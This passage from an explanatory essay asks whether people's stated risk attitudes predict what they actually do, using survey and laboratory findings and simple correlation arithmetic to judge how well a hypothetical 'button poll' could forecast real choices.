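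The general question predicted less well. It was associated with 0.11 standard deviations less distancing, compared with 0.06 to 0.14 for the choices about money, so it no longer had its usual advantage over those tasks. We would expect this if the advantage comes from people remembering similar risks, but this is only one comparison.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter if people answer risk questions by describing their past. An insurer can safely assume that most of next year's smokers will be people who smoke now. But it does matter for explaining why people take risks. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) reports a survey of 760 people in which general willingness to take risks predicted how often people took them. But it added nothing once the analysis included impulsivity, the strongest predictor, and the desire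 for intense experiences. Since impulsive people often take risks without weighing them up, asking them calmly how they feel about risk may miss the reason they take them.

### A danger nobody has faced before

The button poll is closer to the imaginary €100,000 investment than to the general risk question, because it asks about a single choice in a situation people have never been in, so they have no past behavior to recall. It is therefore likely to be as noisy and narrow as a laboratory task, and unlike those tasks it involves no payment. The evidence that self-ratings predict who smokes or owns shares gives little reason to think that the poll identifies who would press blue.

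Suppose answers to the poll had a correlation of 0.2 with votes in a real emergency, slightly less than the general question had with choices about the €300 coin flip. Suppose also, for simplicity, that half of people choose blue in the poll and half press blue for real. Then 60% of the people who said blue would press it, and so would 40% of those who said red. The poll would give the correct overall share of blue votes but the wrong vote for two people in five.

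Adding the general risk question to the poll might not help much, because a person may enjoy skydiving but have no wish to die for strangers, or may press blue to protect their children despite hating risk. Questions about the matching area of life predicted risk-taking best in both Germany and the Netherlands, so a pollster would do better to ask about risks people have taken for others, such as stepping in to stop a fight or lending money they couldn't afford to lose.

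Laboratory tasks might also predict risk-taking better if they resembled the vote more closely. In one of Crosetto's experiments, people chose between safe and risky options, then kept a diary of the risks they took or avoided over 14 days. Their choices were significantly related to the diaries only when they knew the possible payoffs but not the odds. Voters in the button puzzle would be in that position too. Crosetto warns that the experiment was probably too small to be reliable.

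A pollster could find out how noisy the answers are by asking the same people again a month later. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.5, the rule for noise implies that neither could be expected to correlate above √0.5, or about 0.71, with a real vote. The limit would be lower if the real vote were noisy too. It might be, since a third of the people in Bostyn's shock experiment switched when they faced the same choice again. Urban can't run this check on an anonymous X poll, but YouGov could ask its panel members the question a second time.
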